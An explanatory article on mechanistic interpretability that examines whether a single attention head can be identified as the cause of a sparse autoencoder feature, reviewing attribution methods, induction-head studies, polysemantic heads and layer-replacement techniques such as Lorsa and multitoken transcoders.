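# Can a single attention head be identified as the cause of a sparse autoencoder feature?

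## Attention heads, SAE features and what it means for one to cause the other

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. Researchers who apply it to language models work largely with attention heads and features. Attention heads are small units in the model's architecture, several to a layer, that move information from earlier words of a text to later ones. Features exist only once researchers have trained a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The SAE breaks each of these vectors into a few components, called features, drawn from a large set. One feature may be active only inside questions, another only in texts about pets.

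The simplest account of which heads produce which features is that a specific head causes a specific feature to activate, and no other head matters much. This is the one-head-one-feature claim.

A feature shows that some piece of information is present at a point in the model, but not how it got there. If researchers know that one head put it there, they can examine that head's weights to find the rule it follows, and can intervene on that head directly. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that their earlier maps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, showed how features influence one another but left out the heads that carry the influence. For a multiple-choice question, the map traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. This explained little because it didn't show why the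 model picked B over A and C.

### How a head produces its output

All the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to that vector, and then an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately, adds its own. The running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel between layers, which does no processing itself and keeps whatever one component adds unless a later one cancels it.

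Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector of token $j$. A head then computes its output at token $i$ in three steps:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O z_i$$

The value vector $v_j$ holds the information the head can take from token $j$, as selected by the matrix $W_V$. To determine which tokens to take information from, the head compares a query vector for token $i$ with a key vector for each token up to and including $i$. This produces the attention pattern $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that goes from token $i$ to token $j$, and the shares for each $i$ add up to 1. The head uses these shares as weights to sum the value vectors into $z_i$, a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, which the output matrix $W_O$ maps into the wider residual stream. For example, if a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one token and 0.1 on another, it adds 0.9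 times the first value vector to 0.1 times the second and multiplies the result by $W_O$.

Many accounts describe an attention layer differently. They join the $z$ vectors of all its heads into one long vector and multiply that by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this comes to the same thing, because one can cut the large matrix into a block for each head:

$$W_O\, z_{\text{cat}} = \sum_h W_O^h z^h$$

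This identity lets us speak of a head's own share in the output, but it holds only within one layer. A head in a later layer takes the outputs of earlier heads as part of its input, so its share depends partly on them. Some architectures also complicate the sum. In Google's Gemma 2 models, a normalisation step after each attention block rescales the block's total output, so the size of one head's share depends on the other heads in the same layer. *Gemma Scope* describes the SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained and released for every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models.

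### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder, which Lieberum and colleagues write as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector from the language model and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of feature activations, most of which the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sets to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The starting weights also affect which features the autoencoder learns. The match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ is never exact, and the difference, called the reconstruction error, is activity in the model that no feature accounts for.

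Every feature thus has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The claim that a head makes a feature activate is about the encoder direction. A feature is also distinct from its concept, the human description of what it responds to. For example, several SAEs may each have a feature for the concept "texts about pets".

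Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted features in this way from a transformer with a single layer. Eight months later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations of GPT-4. In between, the method of keeping most features at zero had changed. The early SAEs used a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and added to the training loss a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty):

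$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

According to Gao and colleagues, this penalty pushes all positive activations towards zero, including those that should be large. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and discards the rest, so the main training loss is the reconstruction error alone. Lieberum and colleagues use a JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a form of BatchTopK that selects the largest values across a whole batch of tokens during training and switches to a fixed threshold afterwards.

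The choice of activation function affects causal claims. With a ReLU or a JumpReLU, a feature's activation depends only on its own pre-activation, the value that enters the nonlinearity, but with TopK it also depends on how that value ranks among those of the other features. Suppose $k$ is 100 and feature F ranks hundredth. If a head H has been suppressing another feature, removing H can raise that feature above F, and F drops to zero although H never added anything to it. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) removes this dependence between features by replacing TopK with a JumpReLU after training. A researcher who keeps TopK has to check for this effect.

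### Where the SAE sits

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in a layer: the attention head outputs, the MLP block output, and the residual stream after both. Whether an SAE is trained on the attention outputs or the residual stream matters a great deal for questions about heads.

An SAE on one attention layer's outputs has only that layer's heads as its input. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs on the $z$ vectors of all heads in a layer, joined end to end. They decided against a separate SAE for each head, because a feature that several heads write together would then have had no chance of appearing as one feature. They also chose $z$ over the layer's final output, where the heads have already merged. In the joined vector each head keeps its own segment, so the encoder direction $w_F$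 of a feature splits into one slice per head, and the pre-activation (leaving out the bias) splits with it:

$$f_F^{\text{pre}} = w_{F,1}^{\top} z_1 + w_{F,2}^{\top} z_2 + \dots + w_{F,n}^{\top} z_n$$

Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads each, the sum consists of one term for each head in the layer, plus the bias.

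An SAE on the residual stream takes as input the sum of everything written to the stream so far. After six layers of GPT-2 Small, that sum includes the token's initial embedding and the outputs of 72 attention heads and six MLP blocks. If any normalisation is held fixed, a feature's pre-activation can still be written as a sum over these components, but a single head now has to stand out among many more of them. Lieberum and colleagues remark that even the output of a whole attention or MLP layer is typically a small fraction of the residual stream.

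The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* shows that the head identified as a feature's cause can depend on how heads are removed. Its author trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12 and looked for the head behind feature 15289. The search covered only the heads in layer 12, although the residual stream at that point also carries the output of the twelve earlier layers (numbering starts at zero). Head 3 appeared to be the cause under the first removal method the author tried, but not under a different one.

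### Induction

That feature responds to repetition, as do many of the features and heads in this debate, because induction is the best understood behavior of attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction as raising the probability of B after the sequence A B ... A. Suppose a text mentions a "blackboard" and later breaks off after "black", and the model splits "blackboard" into two tokens, "black" (A) and "board" (B). A model capable of induction then gives "board" a higher probability, because "board" followed "black" the last time.

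In the small models where researchers first worked out this mechanism, it takes two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "board" also carries the information that "black" came just before. At the second "black", an induction head in a later layer matches the current token to that information, attends to "board" and copies it forward. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about ordinary word pairs don't help with prediction.

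Larger models have looser versions of induction heads. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that match "aunt" with "uncle", or a word with its counterpart in another language. They traced one head in detail, which works on rhyme. Only its matching is loose, and it copies what is at the attended position just as a literal induction head does.

SAEs also learn induction features. Kissane and colleagues report hundreds, each representing that one particular token comes next by induction. The feature for "board" activates on the second X in texts of the form "X board ... X". But an induction feature, an induction head and the model's success at induction are different things, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. In the Gemma-2-2B case, removing head 6 reduced accuracy on the induction task more than removing any other head, yet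 head 6 was never the leading candidate for feature 15289.

### Five claims in one

"Head H causes feature F" can mean at least five things:

- H contributes directly to F: its term in the sum for F's pre-activation is large and positive (contribution).
- F falls, or switches off altogether, when H is removed (necessity).
- H's output alone is enough to activate F, with the other heads blanked out (sufficiency).
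- No other head matters much to F (exclusivity).
- H does little apart from activating F (specificity).

Researchers remove a head by ablating it, which means running the model with the head's output replaced by a value that carries no information about the current text. The claim that a single head causes a feature requires exclusivity as well as some form of contribution or necessity. It does not strictly require specificity, though a label like "the board head" suggests it.

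Two imaginary cases, for a feature with a JumpReLU threshold of 3, show necessity and sufficiency coming apart:

If heads 1 and 2 each add 4, either one alone activates the feature, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If they each add 2, the feature activates only with both, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

Exclusivity fails in both cases. In the case with the larger contributions, removing one head cuts the activation from 8 to 4. A researcher who reports only the 50% drop might well call that head necessary, even though the feature stays on without it.

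For an SAE on one layer's attention outputs, setting H's $z$ to zero changes F's pre-activation by exactly the term that direct feature attribution assigns to H, because the layer's heads run in parallel and the other $z$ vectors stay the same. Zero may not be the right replacement value, however. The equality no longer holds for an SAE on the residual stream, because ablating H also changes the input to the same layer's MLP block and to all the components of later layers up to the SAE, which may amplify or offset the change in F.

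Whether a head is sufficient for a feature, or its exclusive cause, depends on which other heads count. An induction head has nothing to match without a previous-token head in an earlier layer. If heads in earlier layers count, then, an induction head is hardly ever sufficient and never exclusive. Most claims about single heads make sense only if the earlier layers are left intact.

Real heads show the same mismatches. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified eleven heads with strong induction behaviour among the 384 in Pythia 410M, an open research model. Ablating all eleven abolished induction, and ablating only head 14 of layer 11 halved it, although the halving is of a small quantity because the model got only 3.7% of the induction test right to begin with. That head is substantially necessary for induction but not exclusively responsible for it. Nor is it specific to induction, since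 it mainly attends to the first token of the text. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the induction gain, so at the low end the five heads together were barely necessary. Both results concern behaviour and not SAE features, but there is no obvious reason to expect fewer mismatches with features.

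Specificity is probably the hardest of the five to satisfy. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had studied for its role in computing the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split. Heads with several unrelated functions are called polysemantic. Kissane and colleagues inspected the leading features of every head in GPT-2 Small by hand and estimate that at least 90% of its heads are polysemantic. A polysemantic head can still be the only cause of a given feature, but it cannot be reduced to that feature, and ablating it also disturbs its other functions.

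There are three views on whether a single head can cause a feature. The first is that single heads sometimes do, and that researchers can identify them with a suitable SAE and a careful test. The second is that several heads usually write a feature together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) supports this view by describing induction heads as participants in distributed circuits. Kamath and colleagues' results also fit it, since they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop one instance of induction. The third view is that the difficulty lies in the feature rather than the heads. If retraining the SAE can yield different features from the same model, then a claim about what causes one of them may reflect the SAE more than the model.

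## The case that a single head can be the cause of a feature

The claim that a single head causes a feature is most defensible when it covers only some features and takes the layers before the head as given. The architecture gives good reason to expect such features, because each head has its own attention pattern and value matrix. A single head can therefore find one kind of earlier token and copy one kind of information from it without the other heads in its layer. This is enough to represent many concepts. For example, to represent that a text is about pets, a head only has to attend to earlier words such as "dog" or "canine" and copy their content forward. Kissane and colleagues found a feature for this concept, and they consider features of this kind natural to implement with one head.

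Testing whether trained models work this way requires a measure of how much each head contributes to a feature. Kissane and colleagues use two, one based on the SAE's weights and one on the model's activations.

### Measuring a head's share

Weight-based head attribution starts from the feature's decoder direction $d_F$, which splits into one slice per head just as the encoder direction does. When feature F has activation $f_F$, head $k$'s part of what F adds to the reconstruction is $f_F\,d_{F,k}$, which has length $f_F\lVert d_{F,k}\rVert$. Dividing this length by the sum of the lengths for all heads cancels $f_F$ and leaves a score that depends on the weights alone:

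$$s_{F,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{F,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_j \lVert d_{F,j}\rVert_2}$$

In a layer of three heads with two numbers per head, a feature might have the decoder slices (0, 1), (3, 4) and (2, 0). Their lengths are 1, 5 and 2. Dividing each length by the total, 8, gives the heads scores of 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25.

Direct feature attribution multiplies encoder slices by the heads' outputs, so its result can change from token to token. Suppose the same feature has encoder slices (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 0) and a bias of −2. At one token the heads output (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2), and at another they output (5, 4), (1, 0) and (1, 3). The contributions are then:

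| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Sum | Activation after the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1 | 7 | −1 | 7 | 5 |
| Second token | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Setting head 2's output to zero turns the feature off at the first token but not at the second, where the feature depends on head 1. The weight-based score for head 2 is 0.625 at both tokens. A single feature can have different main causes on different texts, so any claim that one particular head causes it has to be about an average.

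To average over many tokens, one can square each contribution, add up the squares for each head, and divide by the total for all heads. In the example, head 2's share is 50 out of 69, or 72%, and head 1's is 25%. Kissane and colleagues call this share the fraction of variance explained.

Direct feature attribution can also go one step further back, to the tokens a head takes its information from. Since $z$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, head $h$'s contribution at token $i$ splits into one term for each earlier token $j$:

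$$w_{F,h}^{\top} z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h \; w_{F,h}^{\top} v_j^h$$

Direct feature attribution is the more plausibly causal of the two measures, because in an SAE of this kind it matches the effect of zeroing a head. The weight-based score comes from the decoder, so it isn't guaranteed to match that effect, and Kissane and colleagues describe it as a proxy. But it needs no text, so a researcher can compute it for every feature in an SAE at once.

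### The "board" feature

The clearest single-head case in Kissane and colleagues' work is a feature for "'board' is next by induction". It comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the attention outputs of the second of two layers in GELU-2L, a small model.

Before looking for the responsible head, the researchers tested their description of the feature against two simpler ones. A general induction feature should activate throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but this one activated only where "board" was due next. A feature that simply meant "board" comes next should activate at the end of a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board". This one activated there only when they put "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. In a million tokens, they found 68 where the text fitted the pattern but the feature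 did not activate. They checked all 68 by hand and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because a stronger repetition pointed to another token.

Head 1.6 (head 6 of layer 1, counting both from zero) accounts for 94% of the variance in this feature's direct attribution over 10 million tokens. When Kissane and colleagues split the attribution by source token, most of the variance came from earlier occurrences of "board", and the share exceeded 99.9% for activations above 5. Head 1.6 is also an induction head by the usual test on random repeated tokens. The attribution therefore matches a mechanism that researchers already understood, in which the head attends to the earlier "board" and copies it forward, and the copy activates the feature.

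The 94% figure can overstate head 1.6's share, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest contributor. If one head always contributed 4 and a single other head always contributed 1, the larger one would supply 80% of the sum but 94% of the sum of squares. Head 1.6 clearly dominates the feature, but another head could still contribute a quarter as much. Whether a contribution of that size matters much depends on how close the feature usually is to its threshold.

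A single example could also be due to chance, so Kissane and colleagues looked for similar features. They selected every feature in the SAE with a weight-based score of at least 0.6 for head 1.6, which gave 586 candidates. For each candidate, they found the token, B, whose probability the feature raises most and drew 200 texts containing B. They expected the feature to stay off before the first occurrence of a pair AB and to activate on A each time the pair recurred. A feature passed if it activated in more than 60% of the cases where they expected it to.

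Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed (77%). In a control group of 500 features that scored below 0.1 for head 1.6, only three passed. Mean-ablating the head, a test that doesn't rely on the decoder weights, also switched off all but seven of the 450.

This is good evidence that the weight-based score is meaningful, because the researchers computed it without running any text through the model and it still predicted how features would behave on text. It also shows that the "board" feature is not an isolated case, since the candidates made up about 5% of the features that ever activate. It is weaker evidence that one head alone produces a feature. A score of 0.6 still leaves 0.4 for the other heads, and neither group included features that scored between 0.1 and 0.6, which are the most likely to be shared. Kissane and colleagues call the exercise a crude proof of concept and expect many false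 positives and false negatives. For example, they note that head 1.4 also shows some induction behaviour, so the SAE may contain induction features that their search for head 1.6 missed.

### Agreement with heads that researchers already knew

GELU-2L is tiny, and an SAE is a trained network that might assign features to heads in ways that have little to do with the model. Kissane and colleagues' results on GPT-2 Small help with both problems, because that model is larger and other researchers had used methods other than SAEs to work out what several of its heads do.

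In layer 9, for example, they found features that activate in sequences of numbers, dates or letters and raise the probability of the next item, such as "17" after "16". The decoder weights of these features point mainly to head 9.1, already known as a successor head because it does this. In layer 10, they found features that lower the probability of a token that has already appeared. The top head for these was 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues had identified in 2023 as a copy-suppression head. Features for repeated tokens in layer 3 pointed to head 3.0, which Wang and colleagues had found in 2023 to detect duplicates. Features that predict a name from earlier in the text had two top heads, 9.6 and 9.9, which Wang and colleagues had listed as name movers.

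The agreement is evidence because the two sets of results could easily have disagreed. Wang and colleagues asked which heads the model depends on for one task, picking the right name to finish a sentence. Kissane and colleagues started from an SAE trained on ordinary web text, with no information about that task or the roles of heads. If the slices of the decoder directions reflected only accidents of SAE training, each of a layer's twelve heads would be equally likely to rank first, and the chance of heads 3.0, 9.1 and 10.7 all matching would be about 1 in 1,700.

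That figure overstates the case somewhat. Kissane and colleagues knew the earlier results and say that they could spot these features more easily because the behaviours were familiar. They didn't list predictions in advance and count the misses. The name features also fit poorly with a claim about single heads because they have two leading heads from the same layer, though the attribution is presumably right.

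A further result from GPT-2 Small is more convincing because the attribution predicted a difference between two heads that later tests confirmed. Layer 5 has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features with the highest weight-based scores for each head, and those for 5.1 seemed to activate only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. This suggested that head 5.1 needs a longer match than head 5.5, which they then tested without the SAE. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the earlier copy of the next token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match got longer, while head 5.5's was already about 0.7 for short matches. They also took real texts with a long match and replaced one token so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's still averaged 0.43.

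### Why the head attended where it did

Direct feature attribution treats the attention pattern as fixed. For the "board" feature, it shows that head 1.6 took its information from "board", but not why the head attended to "board". Kissane and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

The omission can hide a cause. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, describe a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that activates at the end of web addresses, for example on "com" when the head attends to an earlier "://". If the text also contains "twitter", that token draws the head's attention away from "://", which suppresses the feature. Yet "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the feature directly, with a value score of −0.007 against 0.119 for "://". Direct attribution would therefore show a smaller contribution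 from "://" and almost none from "twitter", although "twitter" caused the suppression.

Friedman and colleagues describe features with rules that cover attention as well as content. They use features of the residual stream going into the attention layer and features of a head's output. For each pair of input features, they compute how strongly one, at the current token, makes the head attend to the other at an earlier token, and how much the attended feature raises the output feature. A pair that is high on both measures gives a rule such as "If ... then", meaning that the output feature activates on "then" when "If" came earlier. They report that around 100 such rules describe a majority of the features well, with worse results in later layers. This probably overstates how well the rules work, because they were scored on each feature's strongest activations and on randomly drawn texts where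 it was off, which leaves out the near misses.

Friedman and colleagues also trained their SAEs differently from Kissane and colleagues, using a separate SAE with 2,048 features for the output of each head in GPT-2 Small. Attributing a feature to a head is then trivial, but the match is a result of the set-up and not a discovery. An SAE trained on one head's output can't show whether a neighbouring head writes the same information, and the neighbour's own SAE may well have a feature for the same concept. Friedman and colleagues leave to future work how single-head features combine into features of several heads. Per-head SAEs are useful for finding out what a head does once there is reason to study it, but they can't show that no other head matters.

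Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, study what a head attends to without training an SAE on it. By "features" they mean directions that the model itself uses to represent things, so "directions" is the safer word here. A head decides how much token $i$ attends to token $j$ from the product $x_i^{\top}\Omega\,x_j$, where $\Omega$ combines its query and key matrices. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple parts, turns this product into a sum:

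$$x_i^{\top}\Omega\,x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^{\top}u_k)(v_k^{\top}x_j)$$

Each term is large only if the current token contains the direction $u_k$ and the earlier token contains the matching direction $v_k$. If these pairs coincide with meaningful directions in the model, we can tell from a head's weights which combinations it responds to.

Franco and colleagues first tested this in a toy model where the right answer is known. They represented 20 directions in a ten-dimensional space and trained a head to attend whenever one direction was present in the current token and another in the earlier one. After training, $\Omega$ had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors lined up with the two chosen directions. This happens because $\Omega$ has to give this pair a high score and all other pairs a low one, which pulls its output for the second direction towards the first.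 They prove that the alignment is exact when the model's directions are spread evenly through the space. With directions almost as uneven as those they measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. In a larger toy model, all 20 pairs that the head had to detect lined up with singular vectors.

Nobody knows the true directions in real models, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms of the sum account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others, as alignment would imply. In Pythia-160M, on the name-choosing task that Wang and colleagues studied, one to four terms were typically enough for the heads they examined. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values alone don't explain it.

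These findings make it more plausible that a head is a meaningful unit that responds to a limited set of things. The directions also come from the model's weights, so they do not change when someone retrains an SAE. But the findings give only limited support to the claim that one head causes one feature, because the alignment concerns where a head attends, whereas a feature's activation depends on what the head writes. The evidence from real models is also indirect. Franco and colleagues cite work that found nearly identical singular vectors in several heads, which weakens the case that each head has its own.

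### Causes outside the layer

Direct attribution for the "board" feature also leaves out earlier layers. The 94% is a share among layer 1 heads only, although head 1.6, like other induction heads, relies on information from the previous layer. Kissane and colleagues offer a recursive version of their method that traces a head's input back to heads in earlier layers, but it keeps all attention patterns fixed and can't pass through MLP blocks, because these are not linear. With an SAE on the residual stream, direct attribution leaves out even more, because a head also has indirect effects through later components.

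Attribution patching can take these indirect routes into account. The exact way to measure a head's effect is to replace its output with its output on another input and run the model again, which takes one run per head. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward pass, using the gradient, which gives the rate at which a chosen quantity changes with each head's output. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, apply it to models that process images as well as text. Their quantity is $\mathcal{L}$, the amount of a feature's decoder direction in the residual stream, summed over the text tokens after the image. They compare a clean run with one in which an average vector replaces every image token, and score each head $h$ by

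$$s_h = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\,(z_t^{h,\text{corrupt}} - z_t^{h,\text{clean}})\cdot \nabla_{z_t^h}\mathcal{L}\,\right|$$

where $T$ is the set of those text tokens. The gradient covers every path from the head to the feature's layer, through later heads and MLP blocks too.

Batra and colleagues found that a small subset of heads scored much higher than the rest for features that respond to spatial relations, such as one object being on top of another. Taking the gradient in the clean run or the corrupted run gave largely the same top heads. Head 1 of layer 13 came up repeatedly for questions about one thing being "on top of" another, and it attended to the relevant parts of the image, but it did not do so for unrelated questions.

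This fits the view that a few specific heads matter most for a given feature, now in larger models and with the earlier layers included. It doesn't single out one head, though, and the score has limits as evidence about causes. Because the score is an absolute value, a head that suppresses the feature can score as high as one that activates it. $\mathcal{L}$ uses the decoder direction, so it measures how much of the feature's direction is present, which isn't quite the same as whether the feature activates. A gradient is reliable only for small changes, and removing a head's image information may be a large change. Batra and colleagues supported their top heads with attention maps but did not ablate them, so head 1 of layer 13 is a strong candidate for a cause of these features but has not been established as one.

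## The case that features are shared among heads

Heads and features may not match one to one, either because one head serves many features or because several heads write one feature together. Only the second case directly contradicts the claim that a single head causes a feature, since a head that serves many features can still be the sole cause of a given one.

### Heads with many jobs

Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, based on a review of all 144. For each head, they took the ten features with the highest weight-based scores, read the texts that activate those features most, and judged whether the ten had a common theme. They found a common theme in 14 heads. In head 8.1, for example, each top feature responds to an earlier preposition, such as "with" or "from", and raises the probability of that same preposition. Another eight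 heads had a common theme with one or two exceptions, four had exactly two themes, and the remaining 118 (81.9%) had features of several unrelated kinds. The 90% figure counts every head outside the group of 14 as polysemantic.

This method is better at showing that a head has several jobs than that it has only one. Two unrelated features are enough to suggest two jobs, but ten related features may just be the most prominent ones. The result also depends on how broadly the annotator describes a theme. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to a text's topic and raise the probability of words related to it. The annotator counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, but "keeps track of the topic" is arguably a single job. The ranking also favours features that depend mostly on one head, so the census provides little evidence about features that several heads write.

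The top features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copies digits, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes web addresses, such as the characters after "pic.twitter.com/". Kissane and colleagues tested this without using an SAE. They wrote artificial texts for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. On both tasks, ablating head 10.2 increased the model's prediction error more than ablating any other head in the layer. So head 10.2 does have both jobs, and they aren't a result of how the SAE grouped things, though the test doesn't show that it does either job alone.

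### Features with many heads

Kissane and colleagues also describe a feature for "in a question starting with 'Which'", and three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its direct attribution. As with the "board" feature, squaring understates the smaller contributions. Even if the leading head accounted for almost 80%, the most it could, each of the other two would typically contribute over a third as much as the leading head, so no head can reasonably be called the sole cause of this feature.

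Jermyn, Olah and Henighan suggested in 2023 that heads could share features systematically. Their hypothesis, attention superposition, is that a model has more attention functions than heads, so it spreads functions over several heads. The idea comes from research on neurons, where a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept.

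A toy example shows how two heads could carry out three functions. Head 1 outputs 2 if the text contains a name or a place, and head 2 outputs 2 if it contains a date or a place. The name feature activates when head 1's output minus head 2's exceeds 1, the date feature when head 2's output minus head 1's exceeds 1, and the place feature when the sum of the two outputs exceeds 3.

| Text contains | Head 1 | Head 2 | Name feature | Date feature | Place feature |
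|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name | 2 | 0 | 2 (on) | −2 (off) | 2 (off) |
| A date | 0 | 2 | −2 (off) | 2 (on) | 2 (off) |
| A place | 2 | 2 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 4 (on) |

The place feature needs both heads, since neither reaches the threshold alone. The name feature also depends on both. Head 1 supplies its entire activation whenever it is on, but head 2 makes it specific to names, since the feature also turns on for places if we remove head 2. Direct attribution measured only on texts that activate the feature would miss head 2's role, because head 2 contributes nothing on those texts.

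The arrangement fails when a text contains both a name and a date, because each head then outputs 2 and the place feature turns on by mistake. A model can therefore superpose only functions that it seldom needs at the same time.

In the toy example, each head outputs a single number, so it can't separate its own two functions. Luger and colleagues point out that a real head writes a whole vector, so it can write unrelated results in different directions, and later components can tell them apart by reading that head alone. A neuron needs other neurons to do this because it can only write more or less along one direction. This means that even if nearly every head in GPT-2 Small is polysemantic, the heads don't necessarily share their functions.

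A feature can be shared among heads without superposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use "superposition" only when a layer spreads functions over fewer heads than there are functions. They call a function on several heads simply "distributed". This distinction matters more for explaining how models fit many functions into few heads than for testing the claim that each feature comes from one head. That claim fails for any feature that depends substantially on two heads, whatever the reason.

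### Replacing a layer's heads with smaller units

If heads are the wrong units, researchers can try to learn better ones. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a substitute for each attention layer, called Lorsa, which receives the same input as the layer and learns to predict its output. Lorsa has thousands of small heads (called units here, to keep them apart from the model's own). Each unit $h$ has an attention pattern, but it reads only one direction $w_v$ from each earlier token and writes only one direction $w_o$:

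$$z_i^h = \sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

At each token, only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ are active. He and colleagues replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at a time, and the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000 units, of which 128 are active. A Lorsa unit is much like an SAE feature, with one activation value and one output direction, but it also has an attention pattern that shows which tokens the information came from. These patterns are not fully separate for each unit. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 units share the same query and key weights, because giving each unit small weights of its own made the predictions much worse.

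The Lorsa units look meaningful, and some are versions of known heads, including induction, successor and copy-suppression heads. He and colleagues also had a language model write descriptions of units and of SAE features, then use the descriptions to predict activations. Over 24 comparisons, the Lorsa units did better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15. In Llama-3.1-8B they also found units for arithmetic. For "36+62=", three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

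He and colleagues measured how many of the original heads each unit corresponds to. They expressed the unit's output as a combination of the heads' outputs, averaged over more than a million tokens, and counted the fewest heads that together account for over 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more than three. In the main text, they report that about 25% of units are spread across several heads, which agrees with this count only if "several" means three or more.

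The 90% rule is fairly strict. A unit that got 80% of its output from one head and 20% from another would count as needing two heads, even though one clearly dominates. So half is probably too low an estimate of how many units have a dominant head. But this estimate covers only Lorsa units, which don't capture all of the layer's output. In runs on Pythia-160M that compared ways of setting the starting weights, Lorsa left 11% to 12% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how many heads produce that remainder.

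In Pythia-160M, one head appears to dominate induction as a whole, but it does not dominate every part of it. When He and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to induction, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and the next highest, head 4.6, scored only 0.89. Yet one Lorsa unit, which does induction for the word "you", is split almost equally between head 5.0 and head 5.7, which scored just 0.62 on induction overall.

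Anthropic's interpretability team tested sharing in another way in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained what they call multitoken transcoders. Like Lorsa, these predict the output of an attention layer from its input, but they reuse the model's own attention patterns. Each unit $u$ has a head loading vector, a list of weights $\lambda$ with one entry per head in the layer, which mixes the heads' patterns into a pattern for that unit:

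$$A_{ij}^{u} = \sum_h \lambda_{u,h}\, A_{ij}^{h}$$

The unit computes an activation at each earlier token and moves these activations to the current token using a mix of the heads' attention patterns, weighted by the unit's loading on each head. If a unit has a loading of 0.7 on one head and 0.3 on another, and these heads put 0.8 and 0.2 of their attention on a token, the unit gives that token a weight of 0.62 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The loading vector therefore directly shows which heads a function uses.

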